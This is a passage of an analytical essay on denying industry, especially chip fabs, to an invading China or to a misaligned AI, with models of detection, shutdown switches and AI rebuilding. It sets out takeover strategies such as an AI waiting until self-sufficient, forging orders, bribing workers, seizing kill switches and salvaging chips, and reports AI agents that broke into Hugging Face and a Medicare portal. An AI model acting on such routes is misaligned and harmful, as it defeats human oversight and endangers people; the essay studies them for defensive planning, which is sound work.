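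Harris adds that Taiwan's political and business leaders already treat the chip industry as a reason for other countries to defend the island, whereas he wants it to deter China from invading. These aims conflict to some extent, because foreign governments that expected Taiwan to destroy the fabs on the first day of an invasion would have less to save by intervening. Taiwanese leaders may therefore have good reasons to keep quiet about demolition, even if they would consider it as a last resort.

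### Automatic triggers

An automatic device would prevent Taiwan's leaders from backing out. If they could not switch it off after an invasion began, an offer to spare the fabs in exchange for surrender would be worthless. Beijing would then have to take the threat seriously, no matter how much the Taiwanese would regret carrying it out.

A device that nobody can stop in a war is also hard to stop after a mistake. By Flournoy's estimate, an accidental demolition would cost the world about $2 trillion in its first year. Even a 1% chance of an accident each year would mean an expected loss of $20 billion a year, not counting losses in later years or the danger to people working in the plants. If the government can override the device to prevent accidents, Beijing could press the government to override it during an invasion.

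McKinney and Harris try to avoid false alarms by having the device wait until an invasion is confirmed. But whoever confirms the invasion then has the choice that the device was supposed to remove. Invaders could kill or threaten that person, or cut communications. China might also start with a blockade or the capture of a small outlying island, and it is unclear whether either should count as an invasion. If such steps didn't trigger the device, China would have room to increase the pressure gradually, but if they did, the fabs could be destroyed in a crisis that might have ended peacefully.

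The politics may be even harder. Chan says that any Taiwanese leaders who advocated scorched earth would do themselves serious political damage. The damage would be greater for leaders who asked voters and TSMC's shareholders to accept such a device in working factories. Taiwan could pretend to have one, but many engineers would have to keep the secret.

### Giving the decision to someone else

By 2024 McKinney had come to favour the remote shutoff that Bloomberg had reported. He calls it cleaner in some ways than demolition, because it could stop the machines almost simultaneously and avoid accidental triggering. He also thinks Dutch involvement adds credibility. This is plausible, since the Dutch would not be ruining their own country's main industry, and an army occupying Taiwan could not threaten officials in The Hague with arrest.

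ASML would risk losing business by disabling a major customer's machines, and China, one of its largest markets, could retaliate. But the war would probably put much of that business at risk anyway. A shutoff is also easier to order than an explosion because it can be reversed.

That advantage creates a problem for McKinney's argument. When critics said that destroying the fabs would lock in the worst outcome, he replied that this was the point: "The less locked the outcome, the less effective the deterrent." A shutoff that ASML can reverse leaves the outcome open. Beijing might expect that after a year of chip shortages, governments everywhere would press the Dutch to turn the machines back on. The two-trillion-dollar economic loss that Flournoy cited would then be a reason to give in. The Dutch could refuse by doing nothing, which is much easier than ordering a demolition, but they would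 have to keep refusing for years.

The United States could also threaten to destroy the fabs. It would lose less than Taiwan if they were destroyed, so its threat might be easier to believe, but it too depends on their chips. New American fabs will reduce that dependence somewhat, although the Stimson Center expects domestic production to fall short of rising demand. As the dependence shrinks, Beijing would find an American threat more believable. The Taiwanese would also have more reason to fear that Washington might carry it out too early, or might no longer think the island worth defending.

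## Whether humans could deny industry to a misaligned AI in time

A misaligned AI might not survive losing the industry it runs on, whereas China would survive losing Taiwan's fabs. Like Cotra, the research group AI Impacts argues that an AI would probably doom itself if it killed everyone while it still needed people to run the power plants.

Denial would exploit the same dependence while people were still alive. They would only have to ensure that the AI had less usable industry after a takeover than it gets by cooperating, which would not require defeating it or finding every copy of it. Chipmaking looks like a good target. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an older essay, argues that the industry is extremely centralised and that advanced fabs are vulnerable to governments, though not to terrorists. A few governments and companies could therefore cut off most of the world's supply of advanced chips.

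An AI that understood this would have a reason to keep cooperating. *Silicon Leash*, a post on a personal blog, concludes that neither side could safely turn on the other while the AI depended on chips made by people. The post predicts that this dependence will last at least 10 to 20 years.

### Five conditions

For denial to work, five things have to go right:

1. People notice the takeover while they can still act.
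2. Someone with authority decides to disable the industry.
3. The order reaches the equipment, and whoever is there carries it out.
4. The shutdown covers enough sites that the AI can't manage with the rest.
5. The damage lasts longer than the AI can go without repairing it.

Failing to meet any one of the five conditions is enough to leave the AI with usable industry, so their chances multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that each condition has a 70% chance of being met once the earlier ones have been. The chance of meeting all five is then 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Making one condition certain raises this only to 24%. For a 50% chance of meeting all five, each would need a chance of about 87%.

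The AI's ability probably affects all five conditions, which complicates the calculation. Suppose the AI is equally likely to be clumsy or capable, and each condition has a 90% chance of being met against a clumsy AI and a 50% chance against a capable one. The average for each condition is still 70%, but the chance of meeting all five rises to about 31%. Denial would work 59% of the time against the clumsy AI and only 3% against the capable one, so it would mostly succeed in the less dangerous cases.

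Meeting some of the conditions also makes others harder to meet. Officials who wait for better evidence will find it easier to decide, but they leave less time for the order to reach every site.

Authorisations that expire would be less useful against a misaligned AI than against an invading army. If an army cut the fab's connection, the machines could stop when their authorisations ran out. An AI that was already helping to run the fab would leave the connection alone, so renewals would keep arriving until someone noticed the takeover and decided to withhold them.

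Multiplying the probabilities also treats denial as all or nothing, which is too pessimistic in one way. Disabling half of the world's fabs would still slow an AI that needed many new chips. But an AI that can choose when to act will probably wait until at least one of the conditions is unlikely to hold.

### An army and an AI

Most of the evidence about denial comes from wars, and an AI differs from an army in ways that affect nearly all of these conditions.

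| | Invading army | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visible front line | Usually; the plants nearest to it have to act first | None; it may already be running software inside the plants |
| Warning time | Often days or weeks of visible preparation | Unknown; perhaps none, or months of small signs that nobody connects |
| Control of communications | Can cut or jam them | Might also read or forge messages |
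| Need for human workers | High, but it can bring its own | High until robots can do the work, and it has no workforce of its own to bring |
| Ability to wait | Limited by the cost of keeping troops ready | Possibly long, unless people replace or retrain it |
| Ability to bargain | Its government can offer terms | Could make offers to many people at once, but would struggle to prove that it would keep them |

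The biggest difference from an invasion may be the lack of a front line. Soviet managers could strip Ukrainian steelworks in less than two months because they knew roughly where the German army was and when it would arrive. Managers facing a misaligned AI might not know which plants, if any, it had reached. They would have to disable plants that still seemed to be working normally for their owners.

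Forged messages would make this worse. If a fab received an order to destroy its machines or to stand down, the staff would have to work out whether the government had sent it. An AI that could send enough conflicting orders would not need to block the real one.

The need for workers favours humans. Germany could at least send its own specialists to the Donbas, but an AI that lost the cooperation of workers everywhere could not replace them until it had capable robots.

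### How long people took to notice in 2026

Two incidents at OpenAI give some idea of how much warning people might get. Both involved AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous AI agents had attacked it, but did not know whose they were. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* says that OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack had also affected OpenAI.

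OpenAI reports that it detected suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and concluded the next day that the activity was probably connected to the attack. OpenAI thus identified its own agents as the likely attackers nine days after the break-in began. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the agents appeared to have been active on the open internet for several days before anyone stopped them.

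CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a test but advised that they did not need to stop it. Staff saw part of what was happening two weeks before the break-in, but incident responders did not understand what it meant. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

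The other incident took much longer to come to light. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. The company emailed the responsible agency on 10 September. Agency staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

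OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it, and the news took nine more to reach the prime minister's office. The Australian government had not detected the breach at all, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why its systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Even if OpenAI had found the breach at once, the news would have taken more than five weeks to reach his office, far longer than the 48 hours Aramco needed for its demolitions in the 1950s.

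Neither incident was an attempt to take over industry. OpenAI says the agents were trying to complete tasks or look up answers, and it found no evidence of access to patient records in Australia. An AI that was trying to hide might escape notice for longer. But a takeover of factories would have physical effects, such as missing deliveries and strange orders to staff, which people would probably notice sooner than a few files read on a server.

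OpenAI also says it is improving its monitoring, so the delays may shrink. But people can measure the delay only for incidents they eventually discover, so the recorded cases probably make detection look faster than it is.

It might help to agree in advance which signs count as a warning. Intelligence agencies do this with troop movements, and *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) takes a similar approach to AI. In the Hugging Face case, the alert of 27 June might have been more useful if there had been a rule that certain activity always stops a test.

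### RAND's exercise

Officials who noticed a takeover would still have to work out what was happening and what they could order. In 2025 the American research organisation RAND ran an exercise about this with four different groups of 11 to 14 people. Of the 50 people who took part, 17 were current or former US government officials and the rest were analysts (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). The participants played the senior officials who advise the president on national security. Each session lasted two hours and had two turns.

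In the opening turn, a cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. There were reports of similar attacks worldwide, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the next turn, set a week later, the participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, spread through computer systems around the world and begun taking control of factories. The agents did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

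Participants in every group most wanted to know who had attacked. They thought a Chinese attack would be an act of war and might require the United States to mobilise around Taiwan, while an attack by a rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China to secure networks. They saw no way to do both. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised and preparing to neutralise dangerous robots.

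All four groups of participants also wanted to shut down suspect systems, but they were unsure that anyone could do it and considered the government's ability poor. They didn't know which infrastructure was most at risk, so they relied on the government's general list of critical sectors. The companies that made and operated the systems would have to help, and some were abroad. Some participants suggested building physical shutdown switches into the equipment, because a compromised system might not respond to a remote command. One group added that a rogue AI would probably have compromised much of the telephone and internet network, leaving the government without a reliable way to coordinate a response.

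Participants in two groups discussed whether to ask civilians to destroy systems that might be dangerous. Some favoured it, given the scale of the threat. Others warned that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. Neither group reached agreement. Civilians could act without waiting for orders over a compromised network, but they would probably destroy the wrong things, and nobody could call them off quickly.

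The exercise is good evidence of gaps in preparation, because experienced people asked for plans, lists and secure communications that they did not believe existed, and they had little reason to lie about that. It also shows which choices they disagreed about before anyone had to make them in a real crisis.

RAND's exercise can't show how likely denial is to succeed. Its designers decided that the AI would attack openly and that the government would identify it within a week, so the exercise didn't test whether either would happen. The participants responded to a prepared story rather than an opponent who adapted to their decisions. They also knew that no one would die if they chose badly, which may have made them more willing to recommend drastic action. Most of the shutdowns they discussed were meant to prevent more attacks, and a plan to keep factories from an AI might face different difficulties.

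### Options with global reach

If local shutdowns are too slow, a government might look for one action that affects the whole world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the internet, and specialised AI programs that attack the rogue AI.

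An electromagnetic pulse induces high voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics connected to them. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Even then, the damage is hard to predict, because ordinary buildings weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding reduces it about tenfold, and large data centres may be well shielded.

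Vermeer thinks the pulses might do more harm to the electricity grid. Grid damage would also stop factories, but it would cripple the people fighting the AI. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a nuclear attack and retaliate. He doubts that a government could meet all the conditions that would make this option worthwhile.

Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but probably incomplete. Twelve organisations, nine of them American, run the central servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. If all these servers stopped, most lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the internet would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Vermeer considers this impossible in the time available.

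Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without the internet. The shutdown would also interfere with other forms of denial. A command to stop a lithography machine in Taiwan has to travel from the Netherlands, so a government that cut the network too early would keep its own order from reaching the machine.

The specialised programs would either compete with the rogue AI for computing power or find and delete it. They would leave factories intact, and they could use whole data centres while the rogue AI had to steal its computing power. But a program that people can reliably control may be too restricted to win, and one with more freedom might itself become dangerous. Vermeer thinks this option is more likely to work than the other two, although nobody has built such a program.

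Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop an AI that has spread around the world, and that governments should plan together beforehand and concentrate on prevention. This is discouraging for industrial denial but doesn't settle the question, because he left out strikes on power and computing infrastructure, which are closer to industrial denial than anything he examined. He excluded them because they seemed hard to carry out on a global scale. He also left out local measures, such as cutting the power to data centres, and attempts to deter or bargain with an AI.

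Vermeer also assumes an AI that might be able to survive without human maintainers. The case for denial depends on the period before that, when an AI still needs people to run its power stations and fabs. Local action could achieve more then, if governments had planned it together. Vermeer himself says authorities might prefer to cut power to a group of data centres or a region if they could identify the right targets.

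### If the AI waits

A misaligned AI that knows it depends on human industry may cooperate until that dependence ends. People might end it themselves by building automated mines, power stations and chip plants for ordinary commercial reasons. By the time the AI acted against humans, it would be what Cotra calls self-sufficient, and workers who walked out of the remaining human-run factories would deny it very little.

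Waiting is risky for the AI too. Its developers might discover its aims, retrain it or replace it with a newer system that has different aims. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* suggests that an early misaligned AI might flee because it could not be sure that a more capable successor would share its goals.

Preparing to deny industry to an AI helps less if the AI can wait and build its own. To take invented numbers, suppose a takeover has a 30% chance of success today and a 90% chance once the AI has its own industry, but people have a 75% chance of finding and stopping the AI while it waits. Waiting then succeeds only 22.5% of the time, so the AI does better to act now. If preparations for denial cut its chance of success today to 10%, it will wait instead. Its overall chance then falls from 30% to 22.5%, a drop of 7.5 percentage points instead of 20.

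The result depends heavily on what people do with the extra time. If they had only a 50% chance of catching the AI while it waited, it would wait and have a 45% chance of success whether or not they had prepared to deny it industry. Denial is therefore more valuable if people are also getting better at detecting misaligned systems, or if they keep some essential industries dependent on human workers.

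Preparation also takes time. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a reply to another RAND paper, warns that the security measures it proposes could take years, which would be far too long if AI abilities grow quickly. Negotiating agreements between governments and installing switches inside factories could take just as long.

### If the AI keeps its workers

AI Impacts's argument applies to an AI that kills everyone, but a more careful AI would keep the people it needed. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* describes a simple version in which an AI kills perhaps 1% of the world's population to show its power and frighten the rest into obeying, which would leave the factories, engineers and power stations in place.

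Wartime experience suggests that forced labour would be a poor substitute for willing labour. Each worker in the occupied Donbas mines produced about a fifth as much as before the war, although hunger and missing machines account for part of the drop. At Peugeot's works in France, the chief electrician helped saboteurs choose their targets. A fab would be especially vulnerable to unwilling workers, because small errors can ruin months of production.

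An AI might not need to use force. It could pay people well, and most would have no reason to refuse, because they would be doing their usual jobs for the same company without knowing that anything had changed. Denial would then depend on the few who knew, and the AI could concentrate its bribes and threats on them. The AI's need for many workers would help the humans only if those workers found out and had somewhere safe to go.

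### People need the same industry

Electricity keeps data centres running, but it also pumps water, refrigerates food and powers hospitals. A government that shut down the grid for long enough to stop an AI could kill many of the people it was trying to save. One of Vermeer's conditions for using electromagnetic pulses is that the attack must harm the AI's plans more than it harms people's ability to survive and fight back.

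The Vox article *How to kill a rogue AI* compares the options for stopping a rogue AI with the Russians letting Moscow burn during Napoleon's invasion. But the Russians still had the rest of their country to supply them, and the French had to withdraw for the winter. If people disabled industry everywhere, they would have no undamaged region to retreat to.

Disabling chip fabs would cause far less immediate suffering than disabling power stations. People could live for a considerable time without new advanced chips, although shortages would gradually affect cars, telephones and medical equipment. But disabling fabs would also do little immediate harm to the AI, which could keep running on the chips it already had.

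Cutting power only to large data centres would work faster and spare most homes and hospitals. This seems the most promising compromise, but it works only if people know where the AI is running and the AI can't move to smaller computers elsewhere. Many data centres also have their own generators, so somebody might have to enter the building.

### Who holds the switch

Any system that can shut down the world's fabs would be an attractive target. An AI that seized it could threaten to stop production unless people met its demands, or use it to disable fabs that supplied a rival. It could also trigger a few false alarms so that officials learned to distrust the system. Manual switches are harder to seize remotely, but they need trustworthy people at every site.

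*Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* proposes spreading control over AI data centres widely. Developers, executives, board members and political leaders could each shut down a company's AI services, and the United States and China might hold switches for each other's laboratories. This would make it much harder for an AI or a reckless company to block a shutdown, but it would also let more people cause one by mistake or out of malice.

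Suppose ten people hold such a switch, and each has a 1% chance of misusing it in a given year. If any one of them can act alone, the chance of a false shutdown is almost 10% a year. If two have to agree, it falls to about 0.4%. Requiring two people also makes a shutdown less likely in a real emergency, but perhaps not by much. If each holder has a 30% chance of recognising the emergency and acting, at least one will do so 97% of the time and at least two 85% of the time. On these invented figures, requiring two people seems worthwhile.

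The figures apply only if the holders judge independently. An AI that could send all ten the same forged evidence might cause a false shutdown, or prevent a necessary one, as easily as if there were only one holder. The holders would need separate sources of information and a way to talk to each other that the AI could not access.

### Deterring the AI or buying time

Even if an attempt to deny industry to an AI would probably fail, the threat of it might deter the AI, depending on what it had to lose. Suppose the AI expects a 17% chance that people will successfully deny it industry, and that its takeover succeeds otherwise. It would hold back only if it stood to lose at least about five times as much from failure as it would gain from success. An AI might have that much to lose if it expects to go on working and getting some of what it wants, but it has almost nothing to lose if it expects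 its developers to delete or retrain it next month.

People could improve these odds by offering the AI something for its restraint, but both sides would need a reason to trust the offer. A threat to destroy industry may be easier to believe against a misaligned AI than in the case of Taiwan, because people who expect to die have nothing to gain by sparing the factories. The AI could weaken the threat by promising to keep them alive and comfortable. Many people would want to accept, and a government ready to disable its industry to prevent extinction might hesitate to do so to prevent a takeover it expected to survive.

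If the threat fails, carrying it out could still gain time. An AI that lost access to new chips and some of its data centres for six months would have fewer copies running and need more help from people to recover. Governments could use those months to find its remaining computers and win back control of their networks. For that, they would need working communications and enough industry of their own, so they would have to decide in advance what to leave running.

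## How long an AI would need to rebuild

If people disabled most of the world's industry, a misaligned AI would have to replace it before its own hardware wore out. The closest published forecasts are about the easier question of when AI systems could do without people while the factories are still standing. Two people who have debated even that question at length disagree by decades.

### Two forecasts of self-sufficiency

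Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, counts AI systems as self-sufficient if, with the machinery that sustains them, they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. She thinks such systems might exist within five years and are more likely than not to exist within ten.

An AI with all the necessary skills could still fail this test if people had not built enough robots for it to run a power station. Cotra expects AI companies and chipmakers to fix that shortage quickly, since automation would make their production faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years once AI had the skills.

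In a conversation with Cotra, Timothy B. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median forecast is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's doubts come from writing about robots that worked well but still spread slowly. Six years before the conversation, he reported on small delivery robots at a university and thought they would soon be everywhere. They seemed to need no major breakthrough, and the company behind them has grown a lot since, but most places still don't have them. He also worries about wear, because a robot that has to return to the factory every week when its elbow motor seizes up is not worth building, whereas a human body can work for decades.

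Cotra suspects that software limits humanoid robots more than hardware does. Manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of them a year, so better software could make a whole fleet useful at once. Lee replies that robot hands are still far worse than human hands at tasks such as picking something up without crushing it.

The estimates may differ less in how fast growth would be than in when it would start. Lee expects that going from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots would take 10 to 20 years. If the first 10,000 were built quickly, the number of robots would then have to double every 7 to 18 months, which is fast for manufacturing. Most of his 50-year estimate must therefore be time spent developing the prototype.

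Some of Lee's evidence would not apply to an AI rebuilding by itself. Delivery companies have to make a profit and driverless taxis need regulators' approval, but an AI that had taken over would need neither. Mechanical failures, such as a worn-out motor in a robot's elbow, would still cause it just as much trouble.

Both forecasts assume that people keep building robots, chip plants and power stations. An AI that had lost most of those factories would need longer under either forecast. It is hard to say how much longer, because an AI able to take over might also be much better at engineering than the companies whose progress Cotra and Lee tried to predict.

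### Human workers as a short cut

An AI that still had human workers would not need to wait for capable robots. Cotra asked Lee about a weaker milestone, in which an AI population survives on the labour of a thousand people without special skills, who wear cameras and earpieces and do what the AI tells them. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, though he hopes nobody would put up with it.

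He thinks a thousand people would be far too few and suggests tens of millions, though he says he doesn't know. The jobs are scattered around the world. Even if machines do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody has to be there to do the rest, and somebody else has to climb telephone poles to replace cables. Cotra finds it more plausible that millions of robots could do nearly everything, leaving the remaining jobs to a few thousand people.

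Either number would be higher if equipment had been deliberately disabled or destroyed, because a ruined industry needs many more repairers than a working one, and repair is much harder to automate than routine production.

In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill also put human labour first among three phases of very fast industrial growth: people working under AI direction, then machines that can reproduce themselves, then manufacturing that places individual atoms. An AI that killed everyone would have to skip the first phase.

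### Whether an AI could survive alone

AI Impacts argues that an AI today would probably not survive killing everyone. Power stations need people to run them and replace broken parts. Graphics processors, the chips that run most AI systems, last only about five to seven years. Making new ones requires a global supply chain, and much of the knowledge involved exists only in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job.

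The AI might be clever enough to work out how to rebuild, but it could not be sure until it had tried. If it killed everyone first, its survival would depend on skills it had never tested. Testing them beforehand would risk exposing it, because people would notice an AI practising chipmaking much more easily than they would notice hidden aims. This argument applies only to an AI with long-term goals, since an AI without them might not care whether it survived.

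A reader commented on the AI Impacts post that it overstates the difficulties because it doesn't try to solve them from the AI's point of view. An AI might begin with salvage. It doesn't need the whole electricity grid if it has one chip, a solar panel and a couple of robots it can operate remotely. Whenever the robots find another working chip and panel, the AI can run another copy of itself. The robots can also build more robots from scrap.

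Solar panels typically last 25 to 30 years, and there are millions of usable chips in homes, warehouses and data centres, so the AI would not need to make a chip for a long time. When it did, it could choose methods that human firms reject as too slow, such as electron-beam lithography, which draws a pattern on the wafer with a beam of electrons. This produces far fewer chips per machine than EUV, but the machines are simpler, and an AI in no hurry could build a great many of them.

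The salvage argument works only if an AI as capable as a good engineer can run on very few chips. Today's leading systems use many chips at once. If each robot needed thousands of chips to guide it, the AI would run short of them long before it had enough robots. The robots would also have to build new robots nearly as good as themselves. If each generation were only 95% as precise as the last, the tenth would have about 60% of the original precision, which might be too little to make bearings or motors.

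AI Impacts seems right about an AI that depends on the grid and acts without preparing. The salvage argument is more convincing for an AI that already has robots, a private power supply and a store of parts. An AI's preparations could therefore matter more than its intelligence, and people could look for them.

The same post drew more replies when it appeared on the forum LessWrong as *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*. One reader suggested that an AI might inherit enough automated industry to give it years to learn how to repair and extend it. The reader thought an AI could probably recover any human skill if it knew the skill had existed and could see and handle things as well as people can. Even so, the reader expected that an ambitious AI would need the least time and fewest resources if it kept some humans, possibly for generations.

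Industrial denial would weaken the inheritance argument in particular, because an AI that inherited wrecked factories would have to infer how they had worked instead of studying them in operation.

### A model of regrowth

If a fraction *f* of industry survives and its capacity doubles every *T* years, capacity after *t* years is *f* × 2^(*t*/*T*). It regains its old level after

*T* × log₂(1/*f*) years.

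The number of doublings required is the base-2 logarithm of full manufacturing capacity divided by surviving capacity. Growing from 1% to 100% takes 6.6 doublings, or 6.6 years if each takes a year. Growing from 0.1% to 100% takes about ten doublings, but if each takes only three months, recovery takes 2.5 years.

| Share surviving | Doublings needed | Recovery if *T* = 3 months | Recovery if *T* = 1 year | Recovery if *T* = 2 years |
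|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 10 months | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 1% | 6.6 | 1.7 years | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 2.5 years | 10.0 years | 19.9 years |

As long as the surviving industry can reproduce itself, recovery time depends more on the doubling time, *T*, than on the share of industry that survives. Leaving the AI a hundredth as much industry, 0.1% instead of 10%, only triples the recovery time, while a hundredfold increase in *T* makes recovery take a hundred times as long.

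In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates *T* from the US government's 2017 tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it holds. He calculates that if AI and robots did all the work and nearly all output went into more machines and factories, output would double about once a year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included.

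Binder's result holds up under some large changes in his assumptions. If robots and chips cost ten times as much, growth would hardly slow, because they make up a small part of total output. If half of all output went to consumption, the doubling time would rise to 20 months. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would double in closer to two years. He thinks the true growth rate could be higher than his estimate, since factories in 2017 used methods designed around human workers.

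Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for much faster growth, with an economy that doubles every week. Such an economy could be cut to 1% of its original size and recover in less than seven weeks. Disabling or destroying equipment would then gain people very little time unless it left the AI with nothing that could grow.

Binder's figure is probably too low for rebuilding after most industry has been destroyed. His tables describe a complete economy, with its industries in roughly the right proportions. The 1% that survived a campaign of denial would be spread unevenly across industries. It might include many power stations but no bearing factory, which would delay production of everything that needs bearings.

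In Binder's own account of the transition from today's economy, a bad starting mix slows growth considerably. With few robots at the start and few of the machine tools needed to make them, total production would take several years to double. Because electricity generation is already a large industry and needs a lot of capital to expand, it would take about four years to double and another two to double again. If a surviving 1% of industry grew as slowly as electricity for its first two doublings and then doubled every year, it would need 10.6 years to recover, compared with 6.6 if it doubled every year from the start.

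Salvage would shorten the early years of rebuilding. An AI left with 1% of the old industry could strip the wreckage of the other 99%, much as German engineers in Ukraine repaired manganese mines with machinery from iron mines. Ready-made motors, wiring and machine tools would save much more time than scrap metal, because mining is only about 1% of output in Binder's tables.

Binder also assumes an AI that can do the same work as people at a competitive cost. Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, describes a weaker stage called "adequacy", when machines could just barely keep an industry producing without people. At the later stage of "parity", losing the AI would slow an industry more than losing the people would. An AI that took over at adequacy might need many years for each doubling, even with undamaged factories. *T* could therefore depend more on when the AI took over than on anything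 people did to the machines.

### When no working set of tools survives

The formula assumes that whatever survives can make more of itself. A thousand lathes with no power supply and no way to replace worn parts will not turn into two thousand, however long the AI waits. It would first have to put together a working set of tools, meaning one that can make every part of itself, including the chips that control it. If this takes a start-up time of *S* years, the whole recovery takes

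*S* + *T* × log₂(1/*f*) years,

where *f* is now the share of old capacity that the first working set provides.

Lee guesses that if all the fabs' staff vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, which gives some idea of *S*. Those people would still have electricity, universities and every other industry. An AI with wrecked fabs would have a harder task, unless it learned much faster than people do, as Cotra expects it might.

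If *S* is 20 years, *f* is 1% and *T* is one year, recovery takes 26.6 years, and three quarters of that passes before growth starts. Halving the doubling time, *T*, would save the AI only 3.3 years. If no working set survives, *S* matters most, but it also has the least evidence behind it.

An AI might not outlast a 20-year start-up time. If its chips all failed after six years, in the middle of the range AI Impacts gives, it would stop running 14 years before it could make new ones.

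Real chips would not all fail together, though, which could give the AI far more time. Suppose half the surviving chips fail every six years. An AI that starts with ten million chips and needs at least 10,000 to keep working would have about 60 years (6 × log₂(1,000)). It could extend this by keeping the chips cool and leaving spares switched off.

If people had destroyed 99% of those chips, the AI would start with 100,000 and have about 20 years. The same deadline would apply if all ten million survived but the AI needed a million of them to function. In both cases it would run out of chips about when it finished its first new ones. It would also have fewer and fewer copies of itself working on the problem, which would probably make *S* longer.

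Denial works much better against fabs and existing chips together than against either alone, because the fabs determine how long the AI needs to rebuild and the stock of chips determines how long it has to do so. If people destroyed only the chips, the AI could use the fabs to make more, and if they disabled only the fabs, it might have half a century to learn how to repair them.

### Machines that grow

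Living things reproduce without a supply chain, so an AI that could design them might not need ordinary industry. Cotra can imagine highly intelligent AI systems directing laboratory research that leads to small, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. She finds it hard to confidently rule this out, and thinks AIs might eventually even run inside microscopic, bacteria-like machines that multiply within hours. Lee accepts that a clever enough AI would probably find some solution, but thinks it could take decades.

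A comment on *The industrial explosion*, an essay about very fast economic growth, describes a more concrete way an AI might rebuild. Fruit flies can double their total mass every one to three days. An AI might breed something equally prolific, then use a process like metamorphosis, which rebuilds a caterpillar's body as a butterfly's, to merge many small creatures into larger ones that would build conventional mines and factories.

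At one doubling every three days, a kilogram of such creatures would become a million tonnes in about 90 days. Real fly populations don't grow like this because they run out of food, and feeding a million tonnes of anything would require farming on an enormous scale. No one knows how to make a fly turn into part of a machine operator, either. This approach would shorten *S* only if the research took less time than repairing the old factories.

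A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten objects that tiny self-copying machines would have little advantage over bacteria, because they would have to build themselves from common elements such as carbon and oxygen and get their energy from ordinary chemistry. People can work iron because they burn fuel in a forge, which a microscopic machine cannot carry.

This objection is strong against swarms of microscopic machines that do everything themselves, but weaker against the flies, which are meant to become animals large enough to tend a furnace. An AI attempting either would still need laboratories, and it might not have many left after a largely successful campaign to disable or destroy equipment.

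### Why the last few per cent matter

In the model, destroying the first 90% of industry delays the AI as much as destroying the next 9%. If industry doubles every year (*T* = 1 year), an AI left with 10% of it recovers in 3.3 years. Leaving it only 1% adds another 3.3 years, and leaving it 0.1% adds 3.3 more. During recovery, the AI loses the equivalent of about 2.0 years of normal output in the first case, 5.2 in the second and 8.5 in the third.

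These figures still overstate how much destroying 90% of capacity would set an AI back, because it may need far less than the old level of output. Much of today's industry makes things for people, such as cars, clothes and houses. If an AI could maintain itself with 2% of old capacity, destroying 90% would leave it with five times what it needed. Destroying 99% would leave it one doubling short, and destroying 99.9% would leave it 4.3 doublings short.

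Further destruction can eventually leave the AI without a working set of tools, which adds the start-up time, *S*, to the other delays. If *S* is 20 years, destroying the last working set could delay the AI more than all the earlier destruction. The delay might be permanent if the AI's chips wore out before it could rebuild.

The last few per cent are also the hardest to reach. They would include small workshops, machines in storage and factories in countries that refused to take part. A working set of tools might fit on one overlooked site. If it did, the AI would avoid the start-up time altogether, even if people had destroyed 99.99% of everything else.

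To leave every set of manufacturing equipment incomplete, people could disable every machine of a few essential kinds that only a handful of firms make. This would probably work better than trying to wreck 99.9% of all machines. EUV machines are the obvious candidate for advanced chips, but an AI willing to accept cruder chips could use DUV machines or electron beams instead. The plan would work only if the chosen equipment had no substitute, and an AI with decades to spare could try substitutes that no company has had a reason to develop.
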